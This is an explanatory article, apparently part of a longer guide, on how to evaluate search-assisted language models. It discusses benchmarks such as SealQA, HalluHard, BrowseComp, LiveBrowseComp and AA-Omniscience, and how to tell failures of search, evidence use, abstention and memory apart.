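Sometimes the search results include both a page with the right answer and a page with a wrong or outdated one, and the model follows the wrong page. To check for this, the tester gives the model a fixed set of pages, some correct and some misleading, so that neither the query nor the search engine can affect the answer.

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which an ordinary web search returns conflicting answers or no correct answer. They refined each question until several models repeatedly failed on it, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions. For models without their own search, they pasted Google results into the prompt, so the test doesn't measure whether those models would decide to search.

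The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when it was given the search results. The drop was concentrated on questions it answered better from memory. On questions whose answers never change, accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, while on fast-changing ones it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Poor search results had led the model to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly from memory. This is a reason to count how many right answers become wrong with search, separately for old and recent facts.

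How a model gets its search results also affects its score. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with pasted Google results and 20.5% with ChatGPT's built-in search. GPT-5 rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with built-in search. But Pham and colleagues ran GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so they can't rule out that it found the answers online.

They conclude that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones, but their numbers support this only weakly. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11.8 points where the results were unhelpful and 11.1 where they conflicted. GPT-4.1 gained 3.7 points where the results were unhelpful and 6.9 where they conflicted.

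People find these questions hard too. Five researchers who hadn't written the questions tried a sample of 50 with unlimited use of Google and averaged 38.8%. They averaged 50.4% when given five pages per question, one correct and four conflicting or misleading. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28.0%.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help with misleading results. On the hardest 111 questions, o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 correctly at low, medium and high effort (11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%). These differences are too small to show a trend, but they contrast with the large gains that gpt-oss-20B made from extra effort in BrowseComp-Plus. A plausible reason is that gpt-oss-20B used the extra effort to run more searches, and the evidence it needed was certain to be in the collection it searched.

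Counts of the sources that chatbots cite are weaker evidence. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (News Times, 2026) reports a Forum AI study in which chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT in 35% of answers about foreign policy. An answer may reasonably cite a state outlet for its government's position, so the count doesn't show how often the models were misled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a more direct test, which used questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

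### Using the evidence

In this failure, the model receives the correct passage, but its answer contradicts the passage or adds something the passage doesn't support. The gold-document run checks for this.

GPT-4.1's results on this test depend heavily on the questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 93.5% when given only the verified documents, all of them, and 35.4% when it had to search with the better retriever, so most of its errors when searching were failures to find evidence. On SealQA, it scored only 48.0% even with the correct documents, so better retrieval alone couldn't have raised its score much above that. If *u* in the worked example is 0.48 instead of 0.95, perfect retrieval adds 5 points and perfect use of evidence adds 40, so improving the use of evidence becomes the higher priority.

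Supplying only the right documents makes the task easier than a real search, because it also removes the distracting pages. Pham and colleagues tested the effect of these distractors by putting one correct document among 12, 20 or 30 unhelpful ones. With the correct document first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

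Before concluding that the model misread a document, the tester should check what text the model received. In BrowseComp-Plus, the 512-token limit cut off the answer in every relevant document for 13.5% of the questions. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. If the log listed only links, cases where the answer was cut off would look like misreadings. Some agents do receive the full evidence and still fail to use it.

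Long conversations make these errors easier to see because the model has to support many claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generated two follow-up questions for each conversation, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. For law, research papers and medical guidelines, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command.

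Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search, and search lowered the average rate for both. The table gives each model's rate with search off and then on.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
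| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

The rate rose in two cases, GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Both rises could be due to chance. With 600 programming responses per run, a difference of 3.3 points is about 1.3 standard errors, even if we treat responses in the same conversation as independent.

Fan and colleagues measure bad references and unsupported content separately in answers to research questions. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. So with search, GPT-5.2-thinking usually cited a real paper, but about half the time the paper didn't support the claim. Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open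 from the links they found. Checking only that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

The grader was a model with web search. On a set of about 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time. That agreement is high enough to trust the large drops, but not differences of a few points.

Errors also carried over between turns. In the subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on, and 3–20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In a log, this appears as a later answer that repeats an earlier claim without a new search. Asking the follow-up question in a fresh conversation, with the necessary context but without the model's earlier answer, shows whether the earlier mistake caused the later one.

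### Answering or abstaining

If search finds nothing useful, the model should usually say so. When it doesn't, the log contains a specific, confident answer after results that don't support it. A tester can check for this by removing the gold documents from a fixed collection, running the same questions again and counting how often the model still answers.

In the worked example, search finds nothing on 13.5% of all questions, and the model is right on a tenth of these. If the model abstained on all of them, accuracy would fall only from 78.0% to 76.7%, while wrong answers would drop from 22.0% of questions to 9.8%. Under the scoring rule that deducts *p* points for a wrong answer, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9*p*, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is above 0.11.

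A model needs well-calibrated confidence to abstain sensibly, and search seems to make calibration worse. Kale asked for a confidence score with every answer and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When search was available, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5, because both became overconfident. Better search results narrow the gap. In BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 69 points with BM25 to 55 with the stronger retriever, and GPT-5's fell from 14 to 9.

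The choice of unanswerable questions affects the result. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. A test that uses only invented items will therefore make a model look more careful about obscure facts than it is.

Questions with a false premise test whether a model will reject the question. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in questions about real news events, as a user with a faulty memory might. Models that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Spotting the false detail and finding the true answer were partly separate skills. The model that spotted the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy, behind one that spotted 59% but was better at retrieving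 the facts.

### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published two tests in 2026 that are closer to ordinary use. It is unclear whether search was on in either test, which limits what we can learn from them about the steps above.

In August, Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about fake images and false claims then circulating online, before and after publishing its own fact checks. Several models gave misinformation both times. Full Fact used the models' programming interfaces, where the tester usually has to switch search on. If search was on, the models that erred after publication either didn't find the fact checks or didn't follow them. If search was off, the fact checks couldn't have helped, and the test measured only what the models had learned about recent events in training.

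Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a longer test in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim on the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several models described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

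The same error in a search-assisted answer can have different causes, and only the logs could show which one occurred. An outdated figure could mean that the model didn't search or that it relied on an old page. If the answer applies a rule too widely, the model could have missed the exceptions or found them and left them out.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, but asking them daily exposed changes that a single run would have missed. If an answer is wrong one day and right the next, either the search results changed or the model responded differently to the same results. A tester who saved the search results from the day of the wrong answer can rerun the model on them several times. If the answer is wrong every time, the search results are the likely cause, and if the answers vary, the model's inconsistency is at least part of the cause.

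## Checking whether a search benchmark tests search or memory

Right answers need explaining as much as wrong ones, because a model that scores well on a search benchmark by checking answers it learned in training may do badly when a user asks about something its training didn't cover.

### How OpenAI built BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well agents find obscure facts. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote the benchmark's 1,266 questions. They started with an answer, such as a person or a place, then wrote a question from several facts that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

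Questions written this way are hard to solve but easy to check. No search engine lists television series by the jobs of the actors' fathers, so a searcher has to try many candidates. Anyone who already has the right title can confirm the clues in a few minutes. A good guess from memory therefore helps a lot on BrowseComp, because the model can skip trying many candidates.

BrowseComp's question writers kept a question only if another person couldn't answer it within ten minutes. ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent also had to fail on it. When Allabadi and colleagues later tried three research agents on a sample of 60 questions, none answered any correctly. So in early 2025, memory alone was of little use on BrowseComp, but that has changed with newer models.

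### Closed-book scores on BrowseComp

The paper *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) describes three checks on whether agents really search, then introduces a benchmark meant to make them search. The Decoder's article *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* attributes the work to the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. The article says that agents on established benchmarks mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

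For the first check, the researchers gave six recent models four attempts at each question without any tools. They report pass@4, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, scored 44.5% on BrowseComp. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar test in Chinese.

Two of the models show how similar totals can hide different abilities. All figures in the table are based on pass@4.

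| Model | Without tools | Added by search | With tools | Share of missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% | 0.62 |

MiniMax M2.5 has the higher total, but with search, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered more of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore looks like the better choice for searching a company's internal files, which neither model saw in training. The Decoder's summary is too strong, because search supplied about 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's total and almost 40% of MiniMax M2.5's.

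In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the search set-up that LiveBrowseComp uses, and the two teams overlap. They regard the gain from tools as a better sign of search ability than the final score. As with SimpleQA, though, the raw gain favours models with weak memories, including their own agent, which had the lowest score without tools of the systems they compared. The recovered share is a fairer basis for comparison, and here it ranks the systems in the same order.

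The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers switched off DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning mode in the closed-book run but left MiniMax M2.5's uncontrolled. If DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned in the search run, as search agents normally do, part of its 49.4-point gain comes from reasoning. A closed-book run with reasoning on would show how much.

Pass@4 also makes memory look more reliable than it is. A model that has the same chance *p* of answering each question on each attempt has an expected pass@4 of

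1 − (1 − p)⁴,

so a chance of only 13.7% per attempt is enough to reach 44.5%. At the other extreme, the model could know 44.5% of the answers and give them every time. MiniMax M2.5's average over the four attempts must lie between 11.1% and 44.5%. The instructions encouraged guessing too, telling models to make a "best educated guess" when uncertain.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compared one attempt with search to several attempts without it on six older question sets. Given enough attempts, models without search often matched or beat the single attempt with search. Repeated guessing doesn't help a user who asks once and can't tell which of several guesses is right.

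Still, a model that correctly names an obscure television series once in four attempts must know something that narrows the choice, since luck alone wouldn't produce the right title. The closed-book score can't show whether the model used general knowledge or had seen the answer key. *LiveBrowseComp* stresses general knowledge, which can help even with questions that never leaked. But *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to write new questions with the same answers but different clues. A model that had memorized the key should do much worse on the new questions, while one with general knowledge should do about as well as before.

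### Searching after the evidence is gone

For the second check, the models could search, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The fixed collection they used, BrowseComp-Plus from Chen and colleagues, still contained many misleading pages, called "hard negatives". Chen and colleagues had collected these by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and running those through Google, which produced an average of 76 distracting pages per question.

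Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with this crippled search. All six models did worse than they had without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, by 36.5 points to 8.0%. Kimi K2.6 fell to 2.3%, less than a tenth of its closed-book score.

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and struggle when it doesn't confirm them. The drop could also have nearly the opposite explanation, that the models gave the search results too much weight. A model that relied on its memory would have kept its first guess when the search turned up nothing, and these models usually didn't.

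Two features of the set-up could also have lowered the scores, and one is the misleading pages. Poor Google results halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the tests by Pham and colleagues described earlier, so a collection full of near misses could easily have a similar effect here.

The other is the instructions, which in the closed-book run told each model to "commit to your best answer". The default search instructions told models to cross-check information from several sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that thought of the right name but found nothing to support it might therefore decline to answer. That would count as a failure, though it would be the right behaviour for someone using the model to check facts. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the Kimi models ran with a different prompt and their scores fell just as steeply.

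Some further runs would separate these causes. A tester could:

- use the search instructions with no tools, to see how much the wording alone lowers the score;
- keep the blocked collection but tell the model it may answer from memory;
- remove the hard negatives and leave only unrelated pages;
- count refusals separately from wrong answers in every run.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) controls the documents more precisely by replacing the search engine with a language model that writes one new document for each query. The tester sets how often that document is true, how often it is relevant and how often its source looks trustworthy. Another model then sorts the final answers into correct, incorrect and abstained. Runs that hit the search limit or fail to produce a properly marked answer are counted separately.

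Their results also show that bad search results don't always override memory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, models answered many questions correctly even when every document they received was false. False documents probably mislead models less there because the facts are familiar.

Rousseau and colleagues chose BrowseComp-Plus as a contrast because they considered its documents too recent for current models to know. The closed-book scores above show that this is wrong for large models. It may be nearly true of the models they tested, which were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and open models with three to eight billion parameters.

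### Where the queries come from

The third check uses the logs. For every query on BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers traced where its key information first appeared. If it appeared in the model's own reasoning before any search result contained it, they counted the query as coming from the model. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% late in the search.

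The count shows that models search by proposing candidates, which is a sensible way to tackle such questions. It doesn't show that the models already knew the answers. A person trying to identify the television series would also think of short-lived shows from the 1990s and look up their casts. Most of those queries would start from the person's own guesses, and most of the guesses would be wrong.

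The researchers also measured how often a model used a supporting document after finding it. They counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rates ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, so more than two-thirds of the supporting documents these models found appear to have gone unused.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, in which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents, including GLM 5.1, on the same benchmark. On the same question, agents that found a gold document usually answered correctly, while agents that found none almost never did. GLM 5.1 found 78.7% of the gold documents on average and answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. Five of the six agents gave most of their wrong answers on questions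 where they had found no gold document.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Each question has about six supporting documents, and several may contain the same fact. An agent that finds all six but uses only the two it needs has a use rate of 33% and still gets the answer right. So the low rate is a poor measure of how often agents waste evidence they need.

An agent that guesses the answer from memory will search for that name and quickly find a gold document. Its log will then contain both the evidence and a right answer, just like the log of an agent that discovered the name through search. So the finding by Liu and colleagues that agents rarely succeed without the evidence does not establish that the answers came from search rather than memory.

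A more direct measure is where the correct answer first appears in the log. If the model writes it before it appears in any search result, search served as confirmation. If it appears in a search result first, the model probably found it there. The share of correct answers in each group would be better evidence about memory than the origin of all queries. This measure would still miss cases in which the model recalled something useful short of the answer, or recalled the answer but didn't write it down.

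### Building questions from the last 90 days

The researchers then built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that depend on facts published in the preceding 90 days. They started from six continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They chose obscure entries to exclude events that a model might pick up from heavy coverage. For example, they favored films with few votes and no box-office revenue, and their filter reduced 459,000 news articles to about 1,000. They also dropped facts that could soon change, such as league standings.

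Trained annotators turned the remaining entries into questions. To qualify, each annotator had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. One annotator started with *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The finished question contains clues about the film's two production companies, its theme of diaspora and the fact that its director also played the lead.

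Other people then checked every question by visiting the cited pages and testing alternative answers proposed by four search agents. They dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones. Only one clue has to be recent, so the answer can be old. In one example, a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 leads to an earlier one in a different program, and the answer is the year 2020.

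Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%, which is strong evidence that the models had not stored the answers. With search, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. These scores are avg@4, the mean accuracy over four attempts, so they are not inflated as pass@4 scores are. The paper describes the drop from BrowseComp as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6.

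To test whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who hadn't helped write them. These people solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and took about as long on both sets. This is the best evidence that the models' scores dropped for some reason other than general difficulty.

### How much of the drop is due to memory

The published scores allow a rough test of whether stored answers can account for the drop. Suppose a model knows a share *C* of the BrowseComp answers, keeps all of those when it searches, and finds a share *R* of the rest. Its score with search is then

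S = C + (1 − C) × R.

On LiveBrowseComp, *C* is close to zero, so the score there estimates *R*. If the model is equally good at finding unknown answers on both benchmarks, the share of BrowseComp answers it must have already known is (S − R) / (1 − R). The paper reports closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus for six models, and the last column shows this share for each of them.

| Model | Closed-book (pass@4) | BrowseComp with search (avg@4) | LiveBrowseComp with search (avg@4) | Share it must have known |
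|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 45% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 37% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 43% |

Stored answers come close to explaining the whole drop only for MiniMax M2.5. To explain it for the other five models, each would need to have stored about 1.7 to 2.2 times as many answers as it produced in four closed-book attempts. The true gap is probably wider, because pass@4 overstates what a model can produce in one attempt.

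Models with higher closed-book scores did not clearly drop more. MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1, but it dropped by 32.4 points and GLM 5.1 by 34.1. Across the six models, the correlation between closed-book score and drop is only about 0.3.

Partial knowledge could explain some of the gap. A model may not know which series fits all the clues but may know several shows that one of the actors appeared in, so it has good places to start searching. It has fewer for an obscure film from last month. The researchers count this partial knowledge as memory too, and there is some evidence for its role in their logs. Agents finished a noticeable group of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, and this group largely disappears on LiveBrowseComp. But the agents could have found some of those BrowseComp answers posted online rather than relying on memory.

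New and obscure facts may also be harder for the models' search tool to find. *LiveSearchBench* suggests that this matters. It made old and new questions in the same way, by comparing copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, taken a few months apart and turning the changes into questions. One batch covers changes from late 2021 and the other from mid-2025. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, answered 20.9% of the 2021 batch from memory and 52.8% with simple retrieval. On the 2025 batch it scored 7.0% and 26.6%. The share of missed questions that retrieval recovered fell from 0.40 to 0.21, so having fewer answers in memory explains only part of the lower score with retrieval. *LiveSearchBench* notes that search engines have little about rare new entries, but also acknowledges that the 2025 questions may happen to be harder.

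The human results count against this explanation for LiveBrowseComp, because people found the new answers as often as the old ones. But people browsed the web as usual, while all the models used one search service that returned at most ten results per query. Running the models with a second search service would show how much of the drop comes from the first one.

### Whether the rankings change

The paper also argues that BrowseComp rankings are a poor guide to rankings on LiveBrowseComp. It compares rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but only 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

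With eleven models, a single one can produce that difference, and here DeepSeek v3.2 does. It ranks last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculating from the published scores gives an agreement between the two tests of 0.77 for all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, BrowseComp agrees better with LiveBrowseComp than with the Chinese test, where the figure is 0.86.

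DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp scores are also open to doubt. The scores, 51.4% in English and 65.0% in Chinese, are identical to those Wang and colleagues took from the developer's own report. Chu and colleagues list the 65.0% as a result achieved with context management, a way of handling long searches that the LiveBrowseComp researchers say they didn't use. So both scores were probably copied rather than measured in the same set-up as the others. If so, the model's rise in the ranking may be an artefact.

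The top four models on LiveBrowseComp scored between 40.0% and 43.2%. With 335 questions, the margin of error on each score is up to about 5 points, so small differences like these shouldn't be read as rankings. BrowseComp seems to be a fair guide to which models search better, but it doesn't reliably predict how often they will find facts they don't already know.

### Other fresh-fact benchmarks

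LiveBrowseComp acknowledges that having people write every question is slow and expensive. Three other designs automate most of the work, but each involves a tradeoff.

*LiveSearchBench* probably takes the least work to create. Software turns Wikidata changes into questions and checks that the database contains exactly one answer to each. Five PhD researchers reviewed the two batches of 300 questions. Because the same procedure works for any period, a tester can compare results on old and new facts without also changing the type of question. However, the questions are limited to what Wikidata records, and some are easy to guess, such as which country will host a conference in 2026.

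In EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues aimed for questions as hard as BrowseComp's. One agent searches the live web and writes a question, a second rejects unreliable or widely known facts, and a third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The final answer must depend on information from 2026, which is stricter than LiveBrowseComp's requirement of a single recent clue. People solved 22% of the questions within two hours.

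The resulting set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Wang and colleagues describe updates as low-cost, but building the set took about 40,000 hours of GPU time, and they give the expense as one reason to update it only once a year. In a sample of 400 questions, 87.8% passed all the human checks.

Their closed-book scores are low but not negligible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese without tools, compared with 46.2% and 38.3% with tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-highest closed-book scores, 6.3% and 10.3%, well above those of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 also powered the agents that wrote the questions, so it may be better at guessing the kind of answer it tends to choose.

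A limit of 40 tool calls also makes scores harder to compare. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% in English at its high reasoning setting but 16.5% at its maximum setting, where it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the questions. Someone who saw only the lower score could wrongly conclude that the model can't search.

*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridRAG-Bench, which generates questions from recent scientific papers. Testers can choose the field and the dates, and every system searches the same collection. Lin and colleagues assume that models can't answer from memory because the papers are newer than the models' training data. Yet four models scored between 22.8% and 43.6% without retrieval.

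Part of this is explained by questions that ask what would happen if a method or condition in a paper were different. In the artificial intelligence set, Qwen2.5-72B got 87.0% of these right when it reasoned step by step with no documents, and 48.5% with ordinary retrieval. General knowledge of the field is often enough to predict such an outcome. A recent source therefore doesn't guarantee that a question needs search, so every new set needs its own closed-book run.

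Even a set that passes this test will become easier to answer from memory as models are trained on newer data. Lin and colleagues use a set of sports questions from March 2024 to show how quickly this happens. Qwen2-72B, with training data up to June 2023, answered 16.2% from memory. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with data up to mid-2024, answered 32.7%. On fast-changing facts, the share rose from 3.8% to 27.4%. The facts in LiveBrowseComp date from early 2026, so its closed-book result of below 2% may already be out of date for newer models.

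Replacing old questions helps prevent models from answering from memory but makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 43% on this year's set and its successor scores 48% on next year's, the successor may be better or the questions may be easier. LiveBrowseComp keeps archived versions so that others can repeat a test, but newer models may be able to answer the archived questions from memory. The best remedy is to run several older models on each new set, without training them on the new facts. If their scores also rise by five points, the new questions are probably easier.

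## Separating facts a model never stored from facts it cannot recall

A closed-book score doesn't show why a model gets questions wrong. The weights may not store the fact, or they may store it in a form that the question doesn't elicit. A grader may also mark a right answer wrong because of its wording. More training data could supply a missing fact but wouldn't make a strict grader more lenient, so knowing the causes of the errors makes a closed-book score more informative about future models.

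### How AA-Omniscience scores memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes closed-book scores for current models on its own benchmark, AA-Omniscience. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised vague ones and dropped those it couldn't repair. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many right answers, to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one source. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard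 enough.

The test is closed-book, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the answers much as on SimpleQA, but with a fourth grade for partially correct ones. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, so "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

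accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, and so does a model that declines every question.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in November 2025, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so per 1,000 questions the model gave 360 right answers and 312 wrong ones. The other 328 answers were partial or missing. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which here is 312 / 640, or about 49%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, reports 48%, a difference explained by rounding. GPT-5,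 at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. That 81% applies only to the 610 questions per 1,000 that GPT-5 did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 494, or 49% of all questions, and its net score was about −10.

### From 39% to 68% in a year

In November 2025 Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, at 39%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.1 with 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and most models score lower on it than on version 1. The 29-point difference therefore probably understates the improvement.

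Newer training data can explain little of the rise, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. There is also little sign that developers trained on the published questions. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. But a selection effect may have contributed, because models from 2025 were used to help judge which questions were hard enough. This would have lowered their scores more than those of later models.

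The formulas also show how much the current leaders differ. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of all questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of questions. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right and 17 more wrong than Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon would suit someone who plans to look up whatever the model declines to answer.

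Claude Fable 5.1 still misses 32% of the questions, and none of the three measures can show whether its weights contain the facts needed to answer them.

### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, tested each fact in several ways to determine whether a model had never stored it (an empty shelf) or had stored it but couldn't recall it (a lost key). The study's benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages.

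One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions fall into three groups:

- Two supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model either continues the sentence or answers a question about the bassist.
- Four supply no text. Two of them ask for the bassist (direct questions), and two ask which band Paterson formed with the others (reverse questions).
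- Four repeat the previous group as multiple-choice questions.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, giving about 4.5 million answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Calderon and colleagues say a model encodes a fact if, without reasoning, it passes at least one of the two questions that include Wikipedia text. They say it knows the fact if it passes all four open questions that don't include the text. These two tests sort the facts into five profiles, shown here for two leading models and for the largest and smallest versions of Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights.

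| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure: encoded but not known, even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall: encoded and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with reasoning: encoded and known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
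| Inference: known with reasoning but not encoded | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. With reasoning, these shares fall to 11% and 12%. By this measure, 87% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro fails to produce are encoded but not recalled, as are 75% of those that GPT-5 fails to produce.

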